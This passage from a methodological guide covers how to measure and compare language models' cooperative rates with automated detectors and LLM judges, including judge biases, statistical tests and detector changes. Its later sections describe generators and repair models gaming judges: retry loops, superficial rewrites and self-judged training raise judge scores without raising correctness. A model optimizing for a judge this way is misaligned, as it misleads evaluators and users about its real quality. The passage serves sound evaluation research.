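In biology, when the models' answers were right, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction turned a lead of about 5 points into a deficit of 33, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but widened the interval to between −64 and +53, because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ identified the right leader but greatly exaggerated the lead. Some of Mistral Large's rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right option through poor reasoning, but they affect the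 comparison in the same way.

Fiedler recommends publishing r − f for each model, and treating a clear difference between models as a warning against a shared correction. But in maths, the shared correction gave a false result even though there was no clear difference. Two models can have the same r − f and the same true rate but very different observed rates. If r and f are 90% and 2% for one model and 98% and 10% for another, r − f is 0.88 for both, but with true rates of 85% the first would score 76.8% and the second 84.8%. Comparing r and f separately would reveal the problem.

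A correction can still be necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a yes-or-no judge with a κ of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the 5% the statistical test should have allowed. He also gives a real example, in which trained raters' scores for 860 essays by students learning English didn't differ significantly between the four essay topics. The average score from six judge models agreed fairly well with people (κ = 0.66), but standard tests on those scores found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002). The models had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 too low. After PPI with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

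Correcting each model's rate separately takes many more human labels. With the detector from the PPI example and 100 labels for each of two models, the margin of error on the difference between their rates is about 8 points, so a real gap of 6.8 points could go undetected. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 800 labels per model. The human labels must also come from each system as it is used, because filtering a model's outputs with the detector changes r and f.

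### Length, style and self-preference

Some causes of uneven errors are easy to predict. A length limit like GriceBench's counts against models that write long answers, while prompted judges often favor long answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists this preference among the known biases of judge models, along with sensitivity to an answer's sentiment and its position in a pair. Length and sentiment still matter when a judge labels one output at a time, but position doesn't.

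Arawjo simulates how a judge's bias towards longer texts could distort a comparison. A new prompt improves a system's writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, so the judge's raw scores change by −0.08 points, which looks like no effect. PPI with 15 human labels for each version estimates an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The researcher doesn't have to know that length caused the error. Arawjo assumed the size of the bias, so the example shows how the correction works but not how strongly real judges favour long answers.

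Judges may also favour their own outputs. A judge might have an r of 90% and an f of 10% on other models' outputs, but an r of 95% and an f of 20% on its own. If the judge and another model both had a true rate of 85%, the judge would score 83.8% and the other model 78.0%.

Measuring self-preference is difficult because a good model may deserve the high scores it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgements of the same answers, rather than with its scores for other models' answers. It finds that writing style and the data used in a judge's later training both affect the bias. *UDA* (2025) compares each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of them. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges rated their own answers lower than the other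 judges did. The other judges may also have been biased, which makes these differences harder to interpret than differences from gold judgements.

Judges can also favour models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle both images and text, found self-preference in every model it tested, though GPT-4o had relatively little. It also paired Qwen-based judges with other models from the same family, and 9 of the 12 pairings showed a bias in the other model's favour. But judges don't always favour their relatives. In Fiedler's biology test, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted only 74.6% of the correct answers from the older Gemma 3, compared with 97.5% of Qwen's.

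The connection can also come from training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "students" against each other on questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

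The bias score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. If each student in a pair wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than the average of 50.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
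| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two question sets, and the individual scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher. In another test, on models of different sizes, the smallest students had the highest scores. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features such as format, which the teacher then rewards. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama show that a model isn't always biased when it judges its own student. All of these models are now old. The main experiment also has no human labels, so it shows that the judges disagreed in a way that favoured their students, but not which judge was closer to the truth.

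Many developers train on text from other companies' models and don't publish the details, so researchers often can't tell whether a judge is related to a generator. Most of these studies also measure win rates or graded scores, which don't give r or f for a maxim. Whatever the cause of the bias, the practical solution is to have people label a random sample of each model's outputs.

### When the human labels are wrong

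All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, although people disagree and make mistakes. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that there is no disagreement or that some agreed procedure has settled it, which is a strong assumption for maxims. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also calls human preferences between two answers noisy, and finds that GPT-5.2 agreed with them in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors.

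Occasional annotation mistakes can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a generator's true cooperative rate is 90%, and the detector has an r of 90% and an f of 5%. Annotators randomly mislabel 5% of violations and 5% of cooperative outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, they correctly label 95 violations but also label 45 cooperative outputs as violations. The detector rightly passes most of those 45, but each pass counts as a missed violation. Its measured r falls from 90% to 63%, and the corrected cooperative rate is 86% instead of 90%.

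The corrected rate of 86% is what the annotators would have reported if they had labeled everything, so in that sense the correction worked. Random mistakes like these also distort comparisons only slightly, reducing a real gap of 10 points to 9. Mistakes that differ between models do more harm. If annotators are harsher on long answers, or on a model they dislike, correcting the detector to match them will build their bias into the result. Hiding the model's name from annotators reduces bias from dislike, but it won't stop them from being harsher on long answers.

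Using more annotators reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each person mislabels 5% of outputs independently, the majority label from three people is wrong 0.7% of the time. With a limited budget, researchers can get extra labels just for the outputs where the first two annotators disagree, though this misses cases where both made the same mistake. Researchers can also have careful experts label a small set of outputs, use those labels to estimate the annotators' own r and f, and then correct the human rate with the same formula.

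*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes how epidemiologists estimate prevalence from imperfect tests when there is no trustworthy standard. These methods require assumptions about how the errors of different tests are related. That is a problem for cooperative rates, because the same fluent but irrelevant answer may mislead both people and language models.

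More labels won't settle a disagreement about what counts as a violation. Careful readers can split evenly over whether an answer says too much without either side making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the distribution of a judge's ratings with the distribution of people's, so it doesn't have to give each item a single correct label. A cooperative rate could similarly count an answer as two thirds cooperative if two out of three people accept it. PPI also works with fractions, so it could still correct the detector's rate. The result would be the average share of readers who find an output cooperative, and it would depend on who those readers were.

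## Comparing models under the same conditions

If one model gets easier prompts than another, or three attempts instead of one, the comparison is unfair even after correcting each model's rate for detector errors. Researchers should test all models under the same conditions wherever a difference could change the rate, and report any differences they couldn't remove.

### What to hold fixed

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
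|---|---|
| Prompts | One model gets more of the vague requests that are hard to answer well |
| Conversation history | A model that sees only the last message repeats what it said earlier |
| Supplied evidence | One model reads the bus timetable, while the other has to guess |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | "Answer in one sentence" makes a model less likely to say too much and more likely to say too little |
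| Length limit | A low limit cuts off long answers, which then look incomplete |
| Sampling settings | One model chooses its words more randomly and makes more slips |
| Reasoning budget | One model works through the question first, while the other answers at once |
| Number of attempts | One model's best reply competes with the other's only reply |
| Detector version and threshold | The same reply passes for one model and fails for the other |

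The number of attempts can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. If 80% of a model's replies are cooperative, and someone draws three independent replies and keeps a cooperative one if there is one, the rate rises to 99.2%. With some other measures, more attempts make a model look worse. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard measure of toxic (rude or disrespectful) language that counts a prompt as a failure if any of 25 outputs is toxic. A model with 2% toxic outputs would fail on about 40% of prompts, assuming the outputs are independent.

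Changing the system prompt can affect one model but not another. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had several versions of Claude Opus review about two dozen scientific papers. Replacing the long default system prompt with a single line cut the share of papers that Opus 4.6 rated as acceptable from 82% to 57%, but didn't change any of Opus 5.5's ratings.

Researchers sometimes lower the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to make results more repeatable. (This setting is separate from the temperature that rescales a detector's scores.) Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that answers a yes-or-no question well 70% of the time would do so 100% of the time at a temperature of zero, because it would always give its most likely answer.

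Evaluators can have length limits too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and that its documentation didn't mention the limit. A response that began politely and became rude after that point would have scored well.

### Bare models, products and pipelines

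Comparing bare models, with each answering once without filters or repairs, supports a claim about the models themselves. A comparison of the apps customers use also tests each company's system prompt, search tools and filters. It supports a claim about what customers get, but can't show whether a good result came from the model or from a filter.

A comparison of pipelines supports claims about whole systems, not about the models inside them. Suppose model A scores 80% alone and 95% with a filter and a repair model, while model B scores 88% alone. A's pipeline beats bare B, but B is the better generator and might score 97% with the same additions. Measuring how much the additions contribute requires running the same generator with and without them. GriceBench's 95.0% is a pipeline figure, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of bare models. A comparison is even less fair if only one pipeline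 had access to the detector that produces the final scores.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Their two reports are good examples of stating what was tested, though the models are now old and the tests weren't about maxims. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic accessed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's API, and that both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models. The results therefore describe the models rather than ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and filters.

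The reports also state their reasoning settings, which differed. Anthropic ran its main automated tests of the Claude models without extended thinking. OpenAI (2025) mostly left reasoning on and labeled the other runs "no thinking". Combining Claude Opus 4's results from both reports would therefore mix two settings. More reasoning didn't always help, since the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off in one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to manipulative prompts.

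Identical conditions can be unfair to some models. Anthropic gave every model tools through a text format built for Claude, instead of using the tool system in OpenAI's interface. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then not using it. Bowman and colleagues blame the format almost entirely. For another test, they used each company's built-in tool system. Built-in systems are usually the better choice for measuring cooperative rates too, because each model should have the same information and opportunities, and a format that one model handles badly prevents that.

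Multi-turn conversations involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI replayed fixed sequences of user messages, which its testers had devised to trip up particular OpenAI models. This kept the user's side identical, but OpenAI acknowledges that the Claude models may have had other weaknesses that these messages didn't test. A replayed message can also stop making sense, as when the user says "The second one, please" to a model that offered no options. Anthropic instead had a version of Claude play the user and respond to what each model wrote, so the conversations made more sense but differed between models. A study of cooperative rates could use replayed messages for the main comparison and a simulated user as a check.

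Refusals can make a comparison unequal even when the prompts are the same. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for false statements. Counting only the answered questions would have meant comparing the models on different sets of questions.

Neither company claimed a precise ranking. Bowman and colleagues write that their average scores have no absolute meaning, because the scores depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

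### When the detector changes

A comparison can also go wrong if the detector changes between tests of different models. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without announcing every update, while researchers kept comparing new scores with published ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old text. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, had 21,744 toxic prompts according to the scores published in 2020. Rescoring with the same detector in February 2023 gave only 11,676, a fall of 46% (the paper reports 49%).

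They also rescored outputs from the 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic) because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6%. When many models have similar rates, a small change in the detector can reorder them.

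Such changes also favour new methods over old ones. The outputs of UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, had an average worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% when its developers published it, and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs some months later. Comparing a new technique's scores from that later date with UDDIA's published figure would have given the new technique an advantage of almost 10 points.

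Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after that date nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs or to score a new model's outputs and compare them with the old results.

Language model judges can change even more. In Guo's largest test, an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus reviewed the same 183 randomly chosen papers with the same instructions, and the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points. The share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. Randomness explains little of this, since rerunning the same version changed whether it rated a paper acceptable for between one and five of about two dozen papers. Telling the models that about 30% of papers get accepted didn't help,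 and the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points on a smaller sample.

The two Opus versions agreed much more about which papers were best than about how many to accept. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Guo's preprint concerns peer review, where the line between a good and a bad paper may be harder to place than the line between a clear and an unclear reply. But a cooperative rate also depends on where a judge draws the line, so it could vary just as much between judges.

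A newer version of a judge model can be more lenient or stricter than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set, but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so reading a few of the comments would not have revealed the problem.

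Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, a researcher can recalibrate its scores. If it ranks the outputs differently, the researcher has to rescore everything. If it can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, the researcher shouldn't use it. They estimate that about 200 calls to the judges are enough to tell which kind of change has occurred.

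The safest approach is to save every output and score all the models with the same version of the detector, including its prompt and threshold. A downloaded classifier such as GriceBench-Detector doesn't change, but a judge that runs on a company's servers might, because the company can reuse a model's name for a different model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checks for such changes by rescoring 12 fixed essays at the start of data collection, when the day changes and at the end. One provider withdrew a judge during the study, and that judge failed all 12 checks because it no longer responded.

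Twelve items are enough to detect that a judge is no longer available, but too few to reliably detect a slight change in it. If an update reversed 5% of a detector's labels, there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 changed. With 200 items, about ten labels would change. Researchers should first run the old version twice on the same items to see how many labels change by chance.

### Intervals and paired tests

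Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 prompts once, and the evaluator finds 440 of A's replies and 420 of B's cooperative. The standard error of a single rate is

SE = √[R(1 − R) / n]

where n is the number of prompts. With 95% intervals, A's rate is 88%, plus or minus 2.8 points, and B's is 84%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the models differ.

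An unpaired test treats the two sets of replies as if they came from unrelated prompts. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.19 points. The gap of 4 points is 1.83 times this standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the models were equally cooperative, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The result isn't significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

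But the models answered the same prompts, and the results for each prompt contain more information than the totals.

| | B cooperative | B not cooperative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperative | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| A not cooperative | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Where both models succeeded or both failed, the prompt doesn't favour either. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 60 prompts where one succeeded and the other failed. If the models were equally good, these should split about 30 to 30. They split 40 to 20, and the test statistic is

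z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58

This gives a p-value of 0.010. The exact version, which calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 in 60 coin tosses, gives 0.013. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points.

The paired test is more sensitive here because the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures had been unrelated, one model would have failed and the other passed on about 121 prompts instead of 60, and the paired and unpaired tests would have given almost the same result. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,000 prompts for each model to match the precision of the paired one. Miller recommends paired analysis wherever possible because it requires no extra data.

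Even with a low p-value, a gap between models may be false because the detector's errors differ between them. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) accounts for such choices in two applications and finds that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Testing the models on more prompts makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows even though another reasonable judge might have given a different estimate.

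### Repeated samples and whole conversations

A generator can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for paired and clustered comparisons, points out that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Drawing several replies to each prompt and averaging their labels reduces this source of noise. If K is the number of replies per prompt, the variance of the rate is

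SE² = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the chance of a cooperative reply varies from prompt to prompt, and W measures how much the result varies when the same prompt is repeated. Collecting more replies per prompt shrinks only W/K. In Miller's example, where success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two replies per question cut the variance by a third compared with one reply, and four cut it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many replies are collected.

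In Miller's example, ten replies to each of 500 prompts would give a margin of error twice as wide as a single reply to each of 5,000 prompts. Treating the ten replies to each prompt as independent would understate the margin of error, so the analysis should use one average per prompt.

Repeating each prompt helps more in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts but leaves the randomness of the replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. With pairing and averaging over many attempts, 2 to 4 points is enough.

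Turns from the same conversation aren't independent either. If a model misunderstands the user in the second turn, it may get the next five wrong for the same reason. When every conversation has m turns, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. (Arawjo's ρ, by contrast, was the correlation between a detector's labels and people's.) Suppose the 500 prompts in the example were really 50 conversations of ten turns each. If the differences between A and B had a within-conversation correlation of just 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.9, and the paired p-value would rise from 0.01 to about 0.06.

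The effect varies a lot between real tests. Miller compared standard errors with and without this adjustment on three tests whose questions came in groups. The adjustment tripled the standard errors for questions about shared reading passages in one test, but raised them by only 10% in another.

A simple way to handle clustering is to calculate A's lead in each conversation and treat the conversations, not the turns, as the sample. Another is to randomly resample whole conversations many times and see how much the difference between the rates varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also compares two sets of outputs from the same model, which is a useful check on the analysis. If the analysis finds a significant difference in much more than 5% of these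 comparisons, something is wrong with it.

### Many models and rates near 100%

Ten models make 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally cooperative, a significance cutoff of 0.05 would produce two or three false differences on average. Comparing them on each of the four maxims would raise the number of tests to 180 and the expected number of false differences to nine.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With 45 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.001, so A's lead over B, with a p-value of 0.01, wouldn't be significant. It would be significant if the researchers had chosen only three pairs to test in advance, including A and B.

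Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used McNemar's test with Holm's correction to see whether newer or larger judge models were more accurate than the ones just before them. Only 2 of their 18 comparisons remained significant, both between the two smallest versions of Qwen3. Giving every judge its own rank would have suggested many more differences than the data supported.

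When most models score near 100%, even a paired test has few differing results to use. If one model has no failures on 500 prompts and another has five, the exact p-value is 0.06, so the difference isn't significant, though it would be with six failures against none. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 98% and 99% requires about 2,300 prompts if the models fail on different ones, even though one model fails twice as often as the other.

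The formula for the interval also fails at 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Yang and colleagues use, gives 99.2% to 100% for a model with no failures on 500 prompts.

Detector errors also limit the comparison. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of cooperative outputs and catches 80% of violations, a model with a true cooperative rate of 99% would get about 14 flags on 500 prompts, and about ten of them would be false. Differences between models with rates this high would mostly reflect the detector's mistakes.

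Harder prompts can separate the models again. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% on an OpenAI test of keeping a password secret, but a harder version with a secret phrase revealed small differences. However, a rate on hard prompts no longer describes everyday use, and the choice of prompts can change which model ranks first. For example, selecting prompts that model A failed in an earlier test would put A at a disadvantage. It's fairer to choose prompts by a rule that doesn't depend on any compared model's results, such as using all requests that human annotators marked as ambiguous.

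To show that two models are equally good, researchers can decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin. A lack of significance isn't enough, since a very small test would also find no significant difference. If two models fail on three and five of 500 prompts, with no failures on the same prompt, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to 1.5 points. That would support a claim that, over many more prompts of the same kind, the same evaluator would give them rates within 2 points of each other, but it wouldn't support a claim that the rates would be within 1 point.

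## When the detector also filters, repairs or trains the generator

Developers often use a violation detector to improve a system's outputs as well as to score them. The detector can reject a draft so that the generator tries again, pick the best of several drafts, flag violations for a repair model to fix, supply preferences for training, or help someone choose a prompt. A cooperative rate measured with the same detector will usually be too high, because the violations that reach users are mostly the ones the detector misses. Testing every system on the same prompts with the same settings doesn't remove the advantage this gives to systems improved with the detector.

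### Rejecting a draft and trying again

In a retry loop, the generator writes a draft and the detector checks it. If the draft passes, the system releases it. Otherwise the generator writes another, up to k drafts in total. If none passes, the system in this example releases the last one.

Retrying leaves the generator as it was and changes only which drafts get out. A draft passes with probability R, and it is cooperative and passes with probability C(1 − f). The share of passing drafts that are really cooperative is therefore C(1 − f)/R. If the drafts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − R)^k. Scoring the released outputs with the same detector gives

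observed rate = 1 − (1 − R)^k

while the true rate is

[1 − (1 − R)^k] × C(1 − f)/R + (1 − R)^k × Cf/(1 − R)

The last term covers cooperative final drafts that the detector wrongly flagged, and is usually tiny. As k grows, the observed rate approaches 100%, but the true rate approaches only C(1 − f)/R. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves an equivalent formula for systems that release nothing when every draft fails.

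Suppose 40% of a generator's drafts are cooperative, and a detector flags 80% of the uncooperative drafts (r) and 5% of the cooperative ones (f). The detector passes 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 50% of all drafts, and 0.38 / 0.50 = 76% of the drafts that pass are cooperative.

| Attempts allowed | Observed rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 58.0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 71.5% |
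| 8 | 99.6% | 75.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 76.0% |

A better generator with a true rate of 85% and one attempt would have an observed rate of 83.8%. The weaker generator, with its four attempts, would appear 10 points ahead when it is really 13.5 points behind. More attempts would raise its observed rate further, but its true rate could never exceed 76%.

The loop still raised the weaker generator's true rate from 40% to 71.5%, so it is worth using with that generator. But the gain looks like 44 points instead of 31.5, and the ranking of the two generators is wrong. With the same loop, the better generator would have an observed rate of 99.9% and a true rate of 96.4%.

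Real drafts aren't independent, because some prompts are harder than others. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B correctly answered competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The overstatement is larger when prompts vary in difficulty. If 70% of drafts are cooperative on half the prompts and 10% on the other half, the average is still 40%. But four attempts give an observed rate of 85.9% and a true rate of 58.2%, which widens the gap from 22 points to 28. On the hard prompts, about two thirds of the drafts that pass are violations.

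Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of limit in programming. They let models retry until a program passed the fairly sparse unit tests of two coding benchmarks, then checked the passing programs with much more thorough tests. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and several models couldn't have matched a single GPT-4o attempt however many times they retried. The researchers point out that using the sparse tests as both filter and benchmark would have hidden these gaps. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

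Retrying mostly makes up for false flags, since the generator can write another good draft, but not when the detector flags a whole class of good answers. A detector with a strict 38-word limit would reject every full explanation, however many times the generator tried, and users would get short answers to questions that needed long ones.

### Why the usual correction fails

Correcting the observed rate with r and f makes it less accurate here. With the same detector, the formula turns the observed 93.8% into 98.3%, although the true rate is 71.5%. If every output has passed, the corrected rate is (1 − 1 + 0.80)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 106.7%. A rate above 100% is obviously wrong, but a reader could mistake 98.3% for a real result.

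The loop has already removed most of the violations that the detector can flag, so the formula's 80% detection rate no longer holds for the released outputs. After four attempts, 28.5% of the released outputs are violations, and the detector flags only about a fifth of those. Its false-flag rate has also fallen, from 5% to about 0.3%. Using these new values in the formula would bring the corrected rate back to 71.5%, but finding them requires people to label outputs from the whole pipeline.

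Once every released output has passed, r and f are both zero for those outputs, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The detector's labels then contain no information about the true rate. A prompted judge may change its verdict on a few outputs on a second reading, but Iyengar notes that a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to accept it too. In one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

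### Picking the best of several drafts

A system can also write several drafts and release the one with the best score. If the detector's cutoff applies to the same score, the best draft passes whenever any draft passes, so the observed rate is again 1 − (1 − R)^k. The true rate can be higher or lower than with retrying. Iyengar shows that, with enough drafts, this rate depends only on how many of the very highest-scoring drafts are good.

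Suppose that 76% of all passing drafts are cooperative, but 90% of those with top scores are. Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts would then bring the true rate to about 90%, well above the 76% limit for retrying. But if the top scores go to fluent answers to a slightly different question, and only 60% of those drafts are cooperative, picking the highest-scoring draft gives a lower true rate than accepting any draft that passes. The observed rate approaches 100% in both cases.

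Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a case in which selection barely helped. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and judged them itself, without running them. The judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate with one program per problem, and 59 points above it when the judge picked the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

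In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) ran a similar experiment with much stronger models and an evaluator that developers use in practice. The judge was the G-Eval metric from the software package DeepEval, set up as its documentation recommends and running on Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. In each of 12 rounds it wrote eight programs, and the two best were the starting point for the next.

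Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from unit tests available to the search. Held-out tests, which had no effect on the search, checked whether the program was correct. Gozel counted a program as "diverged" if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the held-out tests.

| Task | Diverged, first run | Diverged, second run | Programs in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 of 96 | 93 of 96 | Still wrong, with average scores of 0.97 and 0.96 |
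| Parsing durations | 37 of 96 | 41 of 96 | Correct |
| Two other tasks | None | None | Correct |

In the interval task, the winning program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, although they don't touch. The judge described the faulty line accurately and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. None of the visible tests would have exposed the bug.

Gozel calls the search best-of-N, which usually means picking the best of several drafts, but each round built on the last, so a bug could spread from one round to the next. The bug also appeared in the first round, so the search seems to have kept a mistake that Sonnet was already making. That is less alarming than if the search had produced a new way to fool the judge.

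A judge that understood the task would have removed the bug. When Gozel replaced Opus as the judge with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 of 96 programs diverged. Haiku also solved the interval task itself in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one. When Opus had to write its own solution before seeing the candidates, the divergence stopped on intervals but increased on durations, where Opus's solution was wrong.

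The experiment is small, with four tasks, one generator and judges from one company, and Gozel is founding a business that assesses evaluators. But the data are public, and the result is more credible because two of the tasks showed no divergence. Something similar could happen with maxims if a judge was wrong about what makes an answer relevant.

### Rewriting flagged drafts

A repair model receives the flagged draft, usually with the name of the broken maxim, and rewrites it, so the detector influences the wording. As with retrying, violations that the detector missed in the original drafts stay in the output. Repair can also turn a violation that the detector would catch into one that it misses.

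Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the draft says only "Yes." A detector with an eight-word minimum flags it as too short. The repair model changes it to "Yes, the museum is indeed open to visitors on Mondays." The new answer passes but adds no information, and it would still pass if the museum were open only on the first Monday of the month. A retry might have produced an answer that included the opening hours.

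Suppose the weaker generator in the earlier example writes 100 drafts. The detector passes 50, of which 38 are cooperative, and flags the other 50, of which 2 are cooperative. If the detector passes all 50 flagged drafts after the repair model rewrites them, the observed rate is 100%, regardless of how many of the rewritten drafts are cooperative.

| Cooperative drafts among the 50 after repair | True rate of all 100 outputs |
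|---|---|
| 45 | 83% |
| 25 | 63% |
| 2 | 40% |

Good repairs would therefore beat even unlimited retries, but superficial ones would leave users no better off. Retrying doesn't have this risk, because the detector still has an 80% chance of catching each new violation. A repair model that removes only the signs of a violation can bring that chance close to zero.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models successfully rewrote texts to raise their evaluation scores. Zhou cites Pan and colleagues (2024), who found that a judge's scores became inflated when the same model wrote, judged and revised a text.

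### Training on the detector's labels

The detector can also change the generator permanently. One method is to keep the drafts that pass and train the generator to write more like them. *Mining or Synthesis?*, a paper on training models for maths, calculates how many of the accepted examples will be wrong if the detector never rejects a good one. In the notation used here, the share is

(1 − C)(1 − r) / [C + (1 − C)(1 − r)]

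With an r of 80%, this is 3% for a generator with a true rate of 85%, but 23% for one with a true rate of 40%. So a weak generator, which needs the training most, gets the worst examples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also warns that collecting a very large number of drafts makes rare false passes more likely to enter the training data.

Another method trains the generator on pairs of answers, one the detector accepted and one it rejected. Zhou did this with Qwen3 4B on grade-school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made it more likely to write the answers it had accepted. Zhou used an answer key only to measure the true accuracy.

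| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejected (r) | 35% | 9% |
| Correct answers the judge rejected (f) | 4% | 4% |

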